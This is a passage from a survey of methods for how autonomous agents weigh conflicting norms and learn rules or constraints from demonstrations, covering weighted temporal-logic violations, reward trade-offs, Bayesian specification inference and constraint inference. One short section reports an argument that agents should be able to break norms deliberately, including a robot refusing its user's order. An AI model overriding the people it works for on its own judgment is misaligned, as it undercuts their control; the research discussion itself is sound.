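The test case is another vacuum robot, which shares two rooms with a person. It has a duty to keep the rooms clean (weight 1) and norms against interrupting people who are talking (weight 5), getting damaged (weight 200) and letting people get hurt (weight 40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. In one scenario, a puddle on the floor would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits.

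In another scenario there is broken glass, and the person walks into the room with probability 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for one step gives a violation score of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot but again scores only 200, so the robot does that.

The last scenario adds the option of warning the person, who is on the phone and has a 0.8 probability of still talking when the robot arrives. Once warned, the person can step round the glass. The robot can then leave it there forever, which breaks the cleaning norm at every step. The penalty is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 for the interruption and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for the permanent mess. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

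That decision depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.995 instead of 0.99, a permanent mess has a penalty of 200 and the total for warning and leaving is 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass even though the norms' weights are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. But without discounting, any norm that the agent has to break for ever has an infinite penalty, and the planner can no longer compare policies. Averaging the penalty per step avoids infinities, but then a temporary violation has no effect on the result, however serious it is.

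### Learning the weights from behaviour

In the vacuum example, the designer chose the weights. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* tries to recover them from a demonstrator's behaviour when norms clash. The learner already has the formulas, and has to find non-negative weights that add up to 1. (Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing about the behaviour.)

The algorithm compares two policies. The observed policy picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation, where a situation includes the states of all the automata. The norm-following policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the expected weighted violation cost of taking that action and then behaving optimally. The experiment used β = 150, so an action whose C is 0.01 higher than another's is about four and a half times less likely.

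The algorithm measures the gap between the two by relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a)/Q(a))

where P is the observed policy and Q the norm-following one. If the demonstrator always took the same action in some situation, D there is about 0.1 when the norm-following policy gives that action a probability of 90 per cent, and about 1.4 when it gives it 25 per cent. The algorithm adds up these gaps along the paths that the observed policy would take, discounted over time. It then nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the total, and repeats this until they settle. (The direction is approximate, because the calculation ignores the fact that new weights also change what counts as behaving optimally later on.)

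Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a 3 × 3 grid with two norms. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. One norm, with weight w₁, requires the agent to always be in the top-left "good" cell. The other, with weight w₂, forbids it from ever being in the "bad" cell, which lies directly between the starting cell and the good cell.

Suppose first that every move succeeds. The direct route reaches the good cell after two moves and breaks the second norm once, at step 1. The detour through the centre takes four moves, so it breaks the first norm at steps 2 and 3 as well. The direct route's extra penalty is γw₂ and the detour's is (γ² + γ³)w₁. The detour is better when w₂ > (γ + γ²)w₁, a threshold just under 2w₁ if γ is close to 1.

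In the experiment, moves went in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time, and the agent switched to the detour at a ratio of 1.82. Slips also change its behaviour at two higher ratios. Above 9.5, the agent keeps to the right-hand side of the grid, where a slip cannot put it in the bad cell. Above 14, it stops going to the good cell. An agent in the good cell has a 1/15 chance per step of slipping into the bad one. When it tries to leave the bad cell, it has the same chance of slipping against the wall and staying there. It therefore spends about one step in the bad cell for every 14 in the good one, so the bad cell outweighs the good one if w₂ is more than 14 times w₁.

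Kasenberg and Scheutz took one pair of weights from each of the four ranges and gave the learner ten episodes of ten steps. They also added two decoy norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell", which the demonstrator did not have.

| True weights (w₁, w₂) | Demonstrator's behaviour | Recovered (w₁, w₂) | Recovered weights of the decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
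| 0.25, 0.75 | goes round through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | keeps to the right-hand side | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | avoids the bad cell and ignores the good one | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights led to exactly the demonstrator's policy, even in a cell where the learner had never seen the demonstrator act. The weights differed from the true ones, and more observation could not have corrected them, because every ratio between 1.82 and 9.5 produces the same behaviour on this grid. In the second case, the true ratio was 3 and the recovered one about 2.1. On a grid where behaviour switches at a ratio of 2.5, the learner and the demonstrator would act differently.

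The fourth case is more troubling. The demonstrator valued the good cell but always sacrificed it to avoid the bad one. The learner gave that norm no weight and instead gave weight to the decoy, a norm against the good cell. The resulting policy was wrong in some states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β was the cause. That may explain the weight on the decoy, but not the missing norm, because when a norm loses every conflict in the recordings, the demonstrator behaves the same as one who never held it.

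The algorithm also needs a list of candidate norms, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of that list. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining the algorithm with the 2017 search, so that a system could learn several norms and their weights together. They also suggest letting the learner invent dilemmas and present them to the demonstrator, which would help it learn weights that ordinary behaviour does not determine.

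### Whether weighted violations are a reward function again

Minimising a discounted sum of weighted costs is much the same as maximising reward. In the product of the MDP and the automata, with suspending a norm counted as an action, the reward for each step is minus the total weight of the norms the agent suspends. This reward is Markovian, and learning the weights is IRL with formulas as features. Kasenberg and Scheutz note the resemblance to the original IRL algorithm, which also learned a weight for each of several features.

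The objection is also conceptual, because weights undermine one attraction of norms. A rule forbids theft, whereas a reward function only assigns it a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Once every norm has a weight, breaking a norm also becomes a penalty that can be outweighed. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, also choose actions with the smallest weighted sum of violations, and describe this as "a sort of utilitarian perspective".

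One argument for the approach is that it lets an agent break a norm only for the sake of other norms. The shopper in ShopWorld steals when the trinket is worth enough to her, but a sum of violations does not include the trinket's value. The planner in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* first narrows the agent's choice to the actions with the smallest sum of violations, and only then lets it pursue other goals or rewards, so no reward can justify a greater violation. However, this protection depends on the distinction between norms and goals, which the examples blur. "Always be in the good cell" is a goal written as a norm, and so, more or less, is the duty to keep the rooms clean. If a designer wrote "always have the trinket" as a norm, the shopper would steal again.

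An agent with explicit norms can also report which norm it suspended, when, and why. The robot that leaves the broken glass on the floor can report that it suspended the cleaning norm at particular steps because following it would have brought a larger penalty under the norm against damage. A single reward function gives only a total, which doesn't show which standard was broken. A reward function built from a few readable features would do nearly as well, though, so the advantage comes from having readable parts rather than from avoiding reward.

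On balance, the objection is correct about the mathematics. With weighted norms, though, the terms of the sum are sentences, which can refer to the past, and the sum leaves out everyday gains. The weights still have the usual drawbacks of rewards. How the vacuum robot treats the glass depends on numbers that someone made up, and it changes with the discount factor.

### Strict priority

Instead of weighting norms, an agent can rank them and give up any amount of a lower norm to satisfy a higher one. Kasenberg and Scheutz initially propose obeying the most important norms first and using weights only among norms of equal rank. But their algorithm uses weights throughout, and they leave strict (lexicographic) ordering to future work.

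Very unequal weights work almost like a strict ranking, but the two can differ when outcomes are uncertain. In the vacuum example, the penalty for hurting someone for one step is 40,000, so a one-in-a-million risk carries an expected penalty of 0.04. That is less than the penalty for one step with a dirty room, so the robot will take the risk to finish cleaning a step sooner, while a robot with a strict ranking will not.

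The second robot is not obviously better. Strict priority would require it never to vacuum if that made an injury less likely by even one in a billion. Almost everything a robot does around people slightly changes their risk of injury, so the lower-ranked norms would hardly ever affect its behaviour. Ranking the norms avoids having to decide how much risk a cleaner floor justifies, but it treats any added risk as worse than any amount of dirt.

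Ranking rules and weighting them can produce the same behaviour within one environment. The 2025 method of Neufeld and colleagues turns a ranking into penalties, and finite penalties are enough because a finite environment has only finitely many policies that need comparing. Another environment may need different penalties, so a ranking carries over more easily than the weights that enforce it. *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, by Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, uses levels of severity for teams of agents, which look for joint plans that avoid the more critical violations and limit the damage from any that occur.

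Writing norms more carefully removes some apparent conflicts. In an example from Engesser and Ciabattoni, a car should move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind (weight 1), but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car cannot detect whether a cyclist is there. Engesser and Ciabattoni score each action by its worst case, so moving right has a penalty of 2, staying put has a penalty of 1, and the car stays put. The Tufts algorithms use the expected penalty instead, which would make the car move right whenever the chance of a cyclist was below 50 per cent.

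They then rewrite both norms in terms of what the car believes. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it has not ruled one out. The two conditions are never true at the same time, so the norms need no ranking and can have equal weights. A person can now read the priority in the wording of the norms, but someone has to foresee the conflict, which becomes harder as the number of norms grows.

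A fallback duty needs no special weight either. Suppose one norm says not to break the vase, and another says to own up if you do. Someone who breaks it and stays silent violates both norms, while someone who owns up violates only the first, so owning up has the lower total penalty whatever the weights are.

### Trading off rewards learned from several experts

The same problem arises when a system learns rewards instead of formulas. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first uses a form of IRL to learn a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. The system then learns how to weight these functions by repeatedly asking a person which of two trajectories is better. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it after each answer, and picks the pairs of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most possible weights. Meanwhile, it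 trains an agent on the weighted sum of the reward functions.

In one test, Peschl and colleagues gave an agent 75 steps in a burning building with six lost people. The agent learned from a hand-written reward for fighting the fire and 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. A program answered the agent's questions about which trajectory was better, in place of a person. It always chose the one that saved more people and used firefighting only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 of the six people and scored 40.1 for firefighting.

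They compared this with a well-known method that learns one reward function only from such comparisons. After 1,000 questions, that method saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 for firefighting. The test put it at a disadvantage, since it had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward. Still, the test shows that a weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking, "people first, then fire", from a few answers.

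In a larger test, an agent had to divide its time between delivering packages, helping people and cleaning. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired proportions, and the agent came close to most of them. The demonstrations came from two experts, one who helped people and one who cleaned, and both avoided stepping on vases. When they trained an agent only on the rewards learned from these two experts and had the program always choose the trajectory with more broken vases, the agent still broke fewer and fewer. This happened because the weights can only shift the balance between the experts, and both experts avoided vases. The protection would fail if one of them had been careless about vases.

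Weighted sums, of rewards or of violations, also rule out some compromises. Suppose an agent has three options. The first breaks norm A ten times and norm B never, the second does the reverse, and the third breaks each norm six times. No weights make the third option the best. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted total is always 6, while at least one of the others has a total of 5 or less. A person might well prefer the third option because the violations don't all fall on one norm, but no set of answers could teach the system to choose it.

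The result is a set of weights on neural networks. Peschl and colleagues accept some loss of interpretability in exchange for better trade-offs. They also found that an agent trained from scratch on a learned reward function did worse, which suggests that the function had not captured the norm independently of the training that produced it.

### Written norms first, learned norms second

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) ranks written rules, such as laws and safety requirements, above social norms, which a model learns from data. The agent cannot break the written rules, because the system replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It can break social norms, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

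The penalty works through a reputation between 0 and 1, which multiplies the agent's task reward. When that reward is negative, a bad reputation instead makes it worse, up to twice as bad. A breach lowers the reputation at once, and it recovers only gradually while the agent behaves well, at a speed the designer sets. Reputation is part of the state, so the agent remembers that it has misbehaved, though not how.

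In a small grid world, the social norm is to keep off the lawn, and the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the agent can restore its reputation in four steps, the worst route across the lawn is worth 86 and the route around it is worth 67. If recovery takes five steps, the worst route drops to 15, but another route across the lawn is worth 75. The route around wins only when recovery takes nine steps, with 67 against 27 and −8 for the routes across. So the agent still trades the learned norm off against reward, and how much it loses by breaking the norm depends on how far the lawn is from the goal, because it has little reason to keep off the lawn if it can restore its reputation before it gets there.

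The main test was a busy road junction in a traffic simulator. Simulated human drivers took between 217 and 225 time steps to get through. An agent with only the written rules took about 150, because it accelerated violently to avoid waiting. An agent with only the learned norms accelerated as people do but didn't give way, and took about 160. With both kinds of norm and slow recovery, the agent took about 225 steps and on average stayed within 1 km/h of the learned range of speeds. A statistical test found no difference between its driving and that of the simulated humans.

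The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Varys and colleagues tried several recovery speeds before one gave human-like times, and the "human" data came from the simulator's own model of driving. The comparison between the three agents is more informative. The agent that treated all norms as learned and negotiable gave up the norm that prevented collisions because doing so saved time.

HAVA ranks norms by their source, which is only a rough guide to how much they matter. For example, many drivers will cross a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room. If the written rules ban crossing the line without exception, and giving extra room is only a habit in the data, a car using HAVA will stay in its lane and pass close to the cyclist.

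## Ranking candidate rules by probability

The 2017 search at Tufts ended with a list of formulas, some shorter and some better fitting, and left the choice to a person. Two other groups, working at about the same time, asked how probable each rule is given the demonstrations. Bayes' theorem answers this with

P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ)

The prior P(φ) is how plausible the rule φ is before seeing the demonstrations D, and it can favour short rules. The likelihood P(D | φ) is how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were trying to follow φ. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all candidate rules add up to 1, gives the posterior P(φ | D).

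The likelihood can favour a strict rule over an empty one. A strict rule allows fewer trajectories, so each allowed trajectory gets a larger share of the probability. Suppose half of all shoppers who acted at random in ShopWorld would pay before leaving. A recording of someone paying before leaving is then twice as probable under the rule "pay before you leave" as under no rule. Thirty such recordings are about a billion (2³⁰) times as probable, which outweighs any reasonable prior preference for having no rule.

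A learner can also avoid the empty rule without probabilities. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning temporal-logic formulas, describes a method that considers only formulas that fit every example and are within a length limit, and chooses one that none of the others implies. But with this method a single mistake by the demonstrator excludes the right rule, whereas a likelihood can allow for mistakes.

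### Comparing demonstrators with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator satisfies the rule in a certain share of attempts and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. This is the principle of maximum entropy, which many IRL methods also use. Let s be the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and r the share of runs in which an agent acting at random would satisfy it. The model makes each trajectory that satisfies the rule s/r times as probable as it would be by chance, and each one that breaks it (1 − s)/(1 − r) times as probable. Over n demonstrations, these factors multiply to exp(nK), where

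K = s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))

K is the relative entropy between the rate at which the demonstrator follows a rule and the rate at which the random agent does. All candidate rules have the same prior, except that a rule has probability zero if the demonstrator follows it less often than the random agent. Without that exception, a rule and its negation would always score the same.

Suppose rule A holds in 9 of 10 demonstrations and in 50 per cent of random runs, while rule B holds in all 10 demonstrations and in 95 per cent of random runs. For A, nine demonstrations each contribute a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the tenth contributes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the product is 1.8⁹ × 0.2 = 39.7. For B, the product is (1/0.95)¹⁰ = 1.67. The model therefore ranks A above B by a factor of about 24, even though the demonstrator broke A once and never broke B. If A had held in only 6 of 10 demonstrations,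 its product would have been 1.2 and B would have ranked higher.

This is sensible, since an agent with no rule would nearly always satisfy B. But it makes learning norms harder, because many prohibitions are like B. For example, most ways of moving around a room don't involve hitting anyone. With r at 95 per cent, it takes 45 flawless demonstrations to make such a rule ten times as probable as no rule.

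The model also counts each trajectory as either satisfying or breaking the rule, which the Tufts violation cost was designed to avoid. It can therefore handle a demonstrator who sometimes fails completely, but not one who always falls short, even slightly. In SlimChance, the demonstrator tries to stay in the good state but almost always fails, so no recording satisfies "always be in the good state". The success rate of 0 is below even the tiny rate for random actions, so the true rule gets probability zero.

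### A robot that must not recharge while wet

Calculating r is slow because it amounts to counting all the trajectories that satisfy a rule. The search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues calculates r less often by using the implications between rules. If two rules hold in the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter rule is no more likely to hold by chance, so it scores at least as high. The search starts from the rule that no trajectory can satisfy and moves towards looser ones. It calculates r only when a rule holds in more demonstrations than each of the stricter rules directly before it.

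The same fact creates a risk of overfitting. If the candidates included the rule "follow one of exactly these recorded trajectories", it would rank above all the others. The model gives no advantage to short formulas, so preventing this depends on which candidates someone supplies.

In the experiment, a robot on a grid already knows that it must reach a recharging tile (yellow) and keep off lava (red). An operator gives five demonstrations to teach it a further rule, that after stepping in water (blue) it must visit a drying tile (brown) before it recharges. The search had 930 candidates, and found

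H ((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

Here H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far" and S means "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is recharging and has been in water at some point, it has stayed out of the water since it last dried off. This is the intended rule. The search took about 95 seconds and calculated r for 172 candidates. However, this is only one success, and someone had chosen the demonstrations to show the rule.

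Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues were mainly interested in how the robot combines a newly learned rule with what it already knew. They treat a rule as a reward of 1 for a whole trajectory that satisfies it and 0 for one that does not. Joining two rules with "and" means taking the smaller of the two rewards, so an agent can earn 1 only by satisfying both. Adding two ordinary reward functions gives no such guarantee, because the result depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor.

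They illustrate the danger with a reward function that maximum-entropy IRL learned for the simpler task of recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best route avoided the lava. After they removed one recharging tile, the best route under the same reward function and discount factor went through the lava.

The argument is correct when the agent can satisfy both rules. If it can't, every trajectory earns 0, and the combined rule gives the robot no reason to prefer recharging while wet to walking through lava. A robot that has already touched lava also has no reason to dry off. The weights in the Tufts work were meant for this kind of case. Since the rules are themselves rewards, the contrast is between scoring a whole trajectory as pass or fail and adding up numbers step by step. Some goals can't be scored as pass or fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede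 that "run as fast as possible" is one, though they suggest that "win the race" would often produce the same behaviour.

### Templates instead of a model of the world

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, dropped the need to know how a random agent would behave. They restricted the rules to a conjunction of clauses from three templates:

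- G τ, something that must always be true, such as keeping away from a threat
- π → F ω, a subtask ω that the agent must eventually complete if a condition π holds
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), an ordering, which says that if ω₁ is needed, ω₂ must not happen before it

The prior includes each candidate clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the orderings. One puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, another splits them into several sequences, and the third arranges them in branching trees, which tends to produce longer chains.

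To calculate the likelihood, they treat the 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false clauses in a formula with N clauses as equally probable. A demonstration that satisfies the formula therefore has a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ, while one that breaks it has a small fixed likelihood ε. Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles its likelihood.

There are far too many formulas to score them all, so a program samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves randomly from one formula to another so that the share of time it spends on each approximates that formula's posterior probability. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples. The resulting probability distribution over formulas also gives a measure of confidence when the system judges whether a new attempt is acceptable.

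They first tested this on a simulated agent that had to visit points on a map while avoiding threats. In one task it had to visit three of five points in a fixed order and the other two at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors that allowed it. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. When they replaced the likelihood with one that ignored the number of clauses, the method tended to return simple formulas that fitted everything but explained little.

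In the second test, people had to set a dinner table with eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. Motion-capture cameras recorded 71 demonstrations. With the prior based on separate sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior based on trees, the most probable formula had an extra clause requiring the fork to go down before the spoon. This wasn't one of the rules, but people had done it in 67 of the demonstrations.

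The likelihood function makes this kind of error easy because the extra clause doubles the likelihood of each of the 67 demonstrations that satisfy it. Leaving the prior aside, the four exceptions outweigh this only if each reduces the likelihood by a factor of more than about 110,000. Assuming that every clause has a 50 per cent chance of being satisfied by accident also exaggerates the evidence for rules that people often keep by accident. Random agents satisfy Rule B above 95 per cent of the time, and it gained a factor of 1.67 from ten demonstrations when the calculation used that rate. As a single clause in the 2018 model, it would gain a factor of 1,024 from the same number of demonstrations.

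### What negative examples add

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to recorded runs that an expert has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A run can satisfy or break each of a formula's N clauses, and all but one of the 2ᴺ possible combinations break the formula. An unacceptable run that the formula rejects therefore has a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). This is 2 for one clause and 1.001 for ten, so such a run is hardly any evidence about how long the formula should be. An unacceptable run that the formula accepts is strong evidence against the formula, because the run's likelihood is multiplied by ε.

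Negative examples can therefore show that a formula is too weak, but not that it contains a needless clause, because adding clauses only makes a formula reject more runs. To rule out the clause "fork before spoon", the learner needs an acceptable run in which the spoon is placed before the fork.

Shah and colleagues tested the extension on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise had achieved three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than 25 per cent of friendly aircraft. The researchers trained on 18 exercises and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six, then repeated this with different exercises held out until they had covered all 24. The better prior achieved F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.67, 0.71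 and 0.88 on the three objectives. Four recurrent neural networks each scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48.

The networks were a weak comparison because they had learned to predict the most common verdict every time. The formulas are more informative. For the third objective, the most probable formula correctly included the limit on losses, but it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75 per cent of enemy fighters and its strike aircraft to release their weapons. Neither requirement is related to the objective, but both were often met in the exercises that achieved it. An expert can spot the mistake by reading the formula, but the method could avoid it only if some successful exercises lacked these features.

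### Later methods and the size of the problems

Robotics researchers still treat learning from demonstrations as one of two main ways to obtain a rule, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) cites the 2018 method as an example. The other way is to write the rule directly or translate it from ordinary language, which language models have made more popular.

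Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learn more from each demonstration by assuming that the demonstrator is also trying to save effort. If a robot arm takes a long way round an apparently empty space, a rule probably forbids entering that space. Their algorithm looks for a formula under which no small change to the demonstration would save effort without breaking a rule, with some tolerance for inefficiency. It can also learn the boundaries of the regions that the propositions refer to, such as where the cup has to be. Chou and colleagues wanted to avoid negative examples because asking someone to demonstrate a crash can be unsafe.

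Many of these methods use signal temporal logic, which replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on measured quantities and adds time limits to the operators. For example, F[0,5] (speed ≤ 30) requires the speed to fall to 30 or less within five time steps. Such a formula also has a degree of satisfaction, called its robustness. If the lowest speed in that time is 26, the robustness is 4, and if it is 33, the robustness is −3. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) describes the usual learning problem as finding a formula from signals labelled as desired or undesired.

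When there are no undesired signals, a program can generate them. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains two neural networks in turn. One learns a formula that separates the expert's trajectories from incorrect ones, and the other learns a policy to satisfy the formula. The policy's trajectories are then added to the incorrect examples, and the cycle repeats. A person can edit the formula and retrain the policy. However, the procedure labels all the policy's trajectories incorrect, even those that break no rule. As the policy improves, the formula has to distinguish it from the expert by smaller and smaller differences, which may be matters of style. For a car at a junction, Liu and colleagues count both running a red light and stopping too far back as undesired.

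In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner keeps every formula that fits the teacher's answers so far, finds a trajectory on which two of these formulas disagree, and asks the teacher whether that trajectory is acceptable. In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The learner asks about a trajectory in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The teacher rejects it, which eliminates the weaker rule that each pickup must be followed by a delivery at some later step.

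The learner was tested on 36 formulas with two to seven symbols, counting a negated proposition as one. It identified all of them when it compared every remaining candidate, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial labelled trajectories, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions when it could invent any trajectory, and 2.5 when it was limited to trajectories that could occur in a particular environment. The teacher was a program that made no mistakes. The learner discards every formula that disagrees with a label, so one wrong label would permanently eliminate the true formula.

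Errors in the recordings are harder to deal with. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, assume that a faulty sensor has changed up to k readings in each recording, and look for a short formula that fits at least one possible correction. They tested this on a rule that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, their method returned G (AC → occupied), meaning the air conditioning is on only when someone is there. An air conditioner that never comes on would satisfy this formula, even though the intended rule requires it to cool the room. The method returned this formula even though Fahim and colleagues had specified that both propositions must appear in it. On six other rules, the method recovered parts of the formula but never the whole.

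| Method | What it needs besides the demonstrations | Errors it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | how actions change the world, propositions, a finite list of rules, a fixed length of run | any share of runs may break the rule, if the demonstrator does better than chance |
| Shah and colleagues | propositions, and which of them are subtasks, conditions or things to keep true | occasional violations, each with a fixed penalty |
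| Chou and colleagues | how the system moves, the number of propositions, the form of the costs | wasted effort, but no violations |
| Roy and Huang | propositions, a maximum size, a teacher | none |
| Fahim and colleagues | propositions, a limit on errors per recording | a few wrong readings, and some recordings that do not fit |

All of these problems are small. No rule in the 2026 tests has more than three propositions. By Roy and Huang's count, the care robot's consent norm has 14 symbols, twice as many as their longest target. The number of candidate rules has grown from 930 to several million, but in tests where a teacher gave reliable answers. A one-line rule about air conditioning was still too hard to learn from unreliable recordings.

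### When a task specification is a norm

These methods mostly learn task specifications, the conditions an attempt must meet to count as doing a particular job correctly. By Malle and colleagues' definition, such a condition is a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do. The people who set the table kept their wrists away from the centrepiece because the experiment required it, but the same formula would state a norm if waiters in a restaurant corrected one another for reaching over the centrepiece.

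We cannot tell from a formula's form whether it expresses a norm or a goal, because the duty to return a borrowed book needs "eventually" and a goal can begin with "always".

A high posterior probability means that a rule explains the demonstrations better than the other candidates do, not that the rule is a norm. It is a reasonable guide to what a teacher wants when the teacher is trying to demonstrate a rule, as the wet robot's operator was, but customers in a shop are only trying to buy things. As with milk in coffee, more recordings of people putting the fork down first would make the rule more probable without making it any more of a norm.

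Evidence of demand has to come from somewhere else, such as what people do when someone puts the spoon down first. Asking whether a trajectory is acceptable, as Roy and Huang's learner does, comes closer to providing this evidence, provided that members of the community answer and judge what they would accept from one another. Even then, "unacceptable" can mean either that the task failed or that someone broke a rule. The mission commander's labels recorded whether an exercise had achieved its objectives. A squadron that loses a third of its aircraft has failed at its task, but its pilots may not have broken any rule.

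## Learning duties, permissions and prohibitions alongside a goal

The methods described so far look for rules that explain everything a demonstrator does, so they can mix goals and norms in the same formula. A learner that already knows the goal can instead look for behaviour that the goal does not explain. If a customer walks round the staff area to reach the till when going through it would be quicker, she is probably following a rule, as is the robot arm that takes the long way round an empty space.

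### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logics have symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition, and usually define two of them in terms of the third. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, O(¬p), and permitted when it is not forbidden, ¬O(¬p). Most norms also have a condition, and O(p | q) means that p is obligatory when q is true.

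An agent in an MDP takes exactly one action at each step, so obliging it to take one action is the same as prohibiting all the others. An action is therefore obligatory in a state if it is the only one permitted there.

If the demonstrators obey the norms, every action they take is permitted. But a learner has to infer obligations and prohibitions from what nobody did, and people leave most things undone for reasons unrelated to norms. Methods for inferring the two differ mainly in which unobserved actions they treat as forbidden.

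Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also uses a stronger kind of permission, which overrides a prohibition. This kind lets an ambulance driver enter on a red light, whereas a driver at a green light is permitted to enter only in the sense that no ban applies. In LTL, a designer has to write each exception into the ban itself, as in G ((red ∧ ¬ambulance) → ¬enter). Neufeld uses a defeasible logic, in which a general rule holds unless another rule defeats it, so a designer can add exceptions without changing the ban.

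Neufeld, citing a 2015 paper by Governatori and Hashmi, says that LTL is ideal for simple safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms, such as duties that arise only after a breach. For example, a norm might forbid causing harm and require anyone who does so to apologise at the next step.

| What someone does | G ¬harm | G (harm → X apologise) | Both joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
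| causes no harm | kept | kept | kept |
| causes harm and apologises | broken | kept | broken |
| causes harm and stays silent | broken | broken | broken |

The combined formula is equivalent to G ¬harm alone. Someone who has caused harm has already broken it, so it gives them no reason to apologise. A simple safety limit, such as never entering a lift shaft, rarely needs a second rule for what to do after breaking it.

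The difficulty comes from joining the two norms in one formula. The Tufts planner adds up the violations of separate formulas, so it prefers to apologise, just as it prefers to own up to the broken vase. Learning the two norms from behaviour is harder. If no demonstrator ever causes harm, the recordings contain no evidence about apologies. If a few demonstrators cause harm and always apologise, a learner that looks for a single formula may return only the second norm, which allows any amount of harm as long as an apology follows.

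### Norms and constraints

A constraint makes an action impossible for an agent, whereas a norm leaves the action available but makes taking it a violation. An online shop that sends nothing until the customer has paid relies on a constraint. A shop with an open door relies on a norm, because customers can walk out without paying.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that intelligent agents should be able to break norms on purpose, because people can list constraints that cover every situation correctly only in small, controlled environments. Their examples include a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that refuses an order to cross the road because a car is running the red light. They want the authority that enforces the norms to waive the penalty in such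 cases, but not for a taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time. If people break a norm openly in protest, the authority should still penalise them, but should also record the protest as a sign that the norm may need to change. A platform that turns its norms into constraints never gets such signs, because nobody can break the norms.

However, an agent cannot break a constraint even while learning by trial and error, which is a strong reason to use constraints where a mistake could injure someone. Most researchers studying how to learn from detours therefore look for constraints, although they fit the word "norm" less well.

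Such research also tends not to distinguish what an agent may not do from what it cannot do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general driving model that includes speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h and the engine may be unable to produce accelerations above 4 m/s². No recording would show the car exceeding either limit, and their method would infer both in the same way, but only the speed limit is a norm.

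### What a detour reveals

In constraint inference, the learner is given demonstrations and an MDP, including its reward function, and has to find which actions the demonstrator was avoiding. It needs the reward function because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. For example, a learner that doesn't know what customers like can't tell whether a customer avoids the staff area because entry is prohibited or because they dislike the smell.

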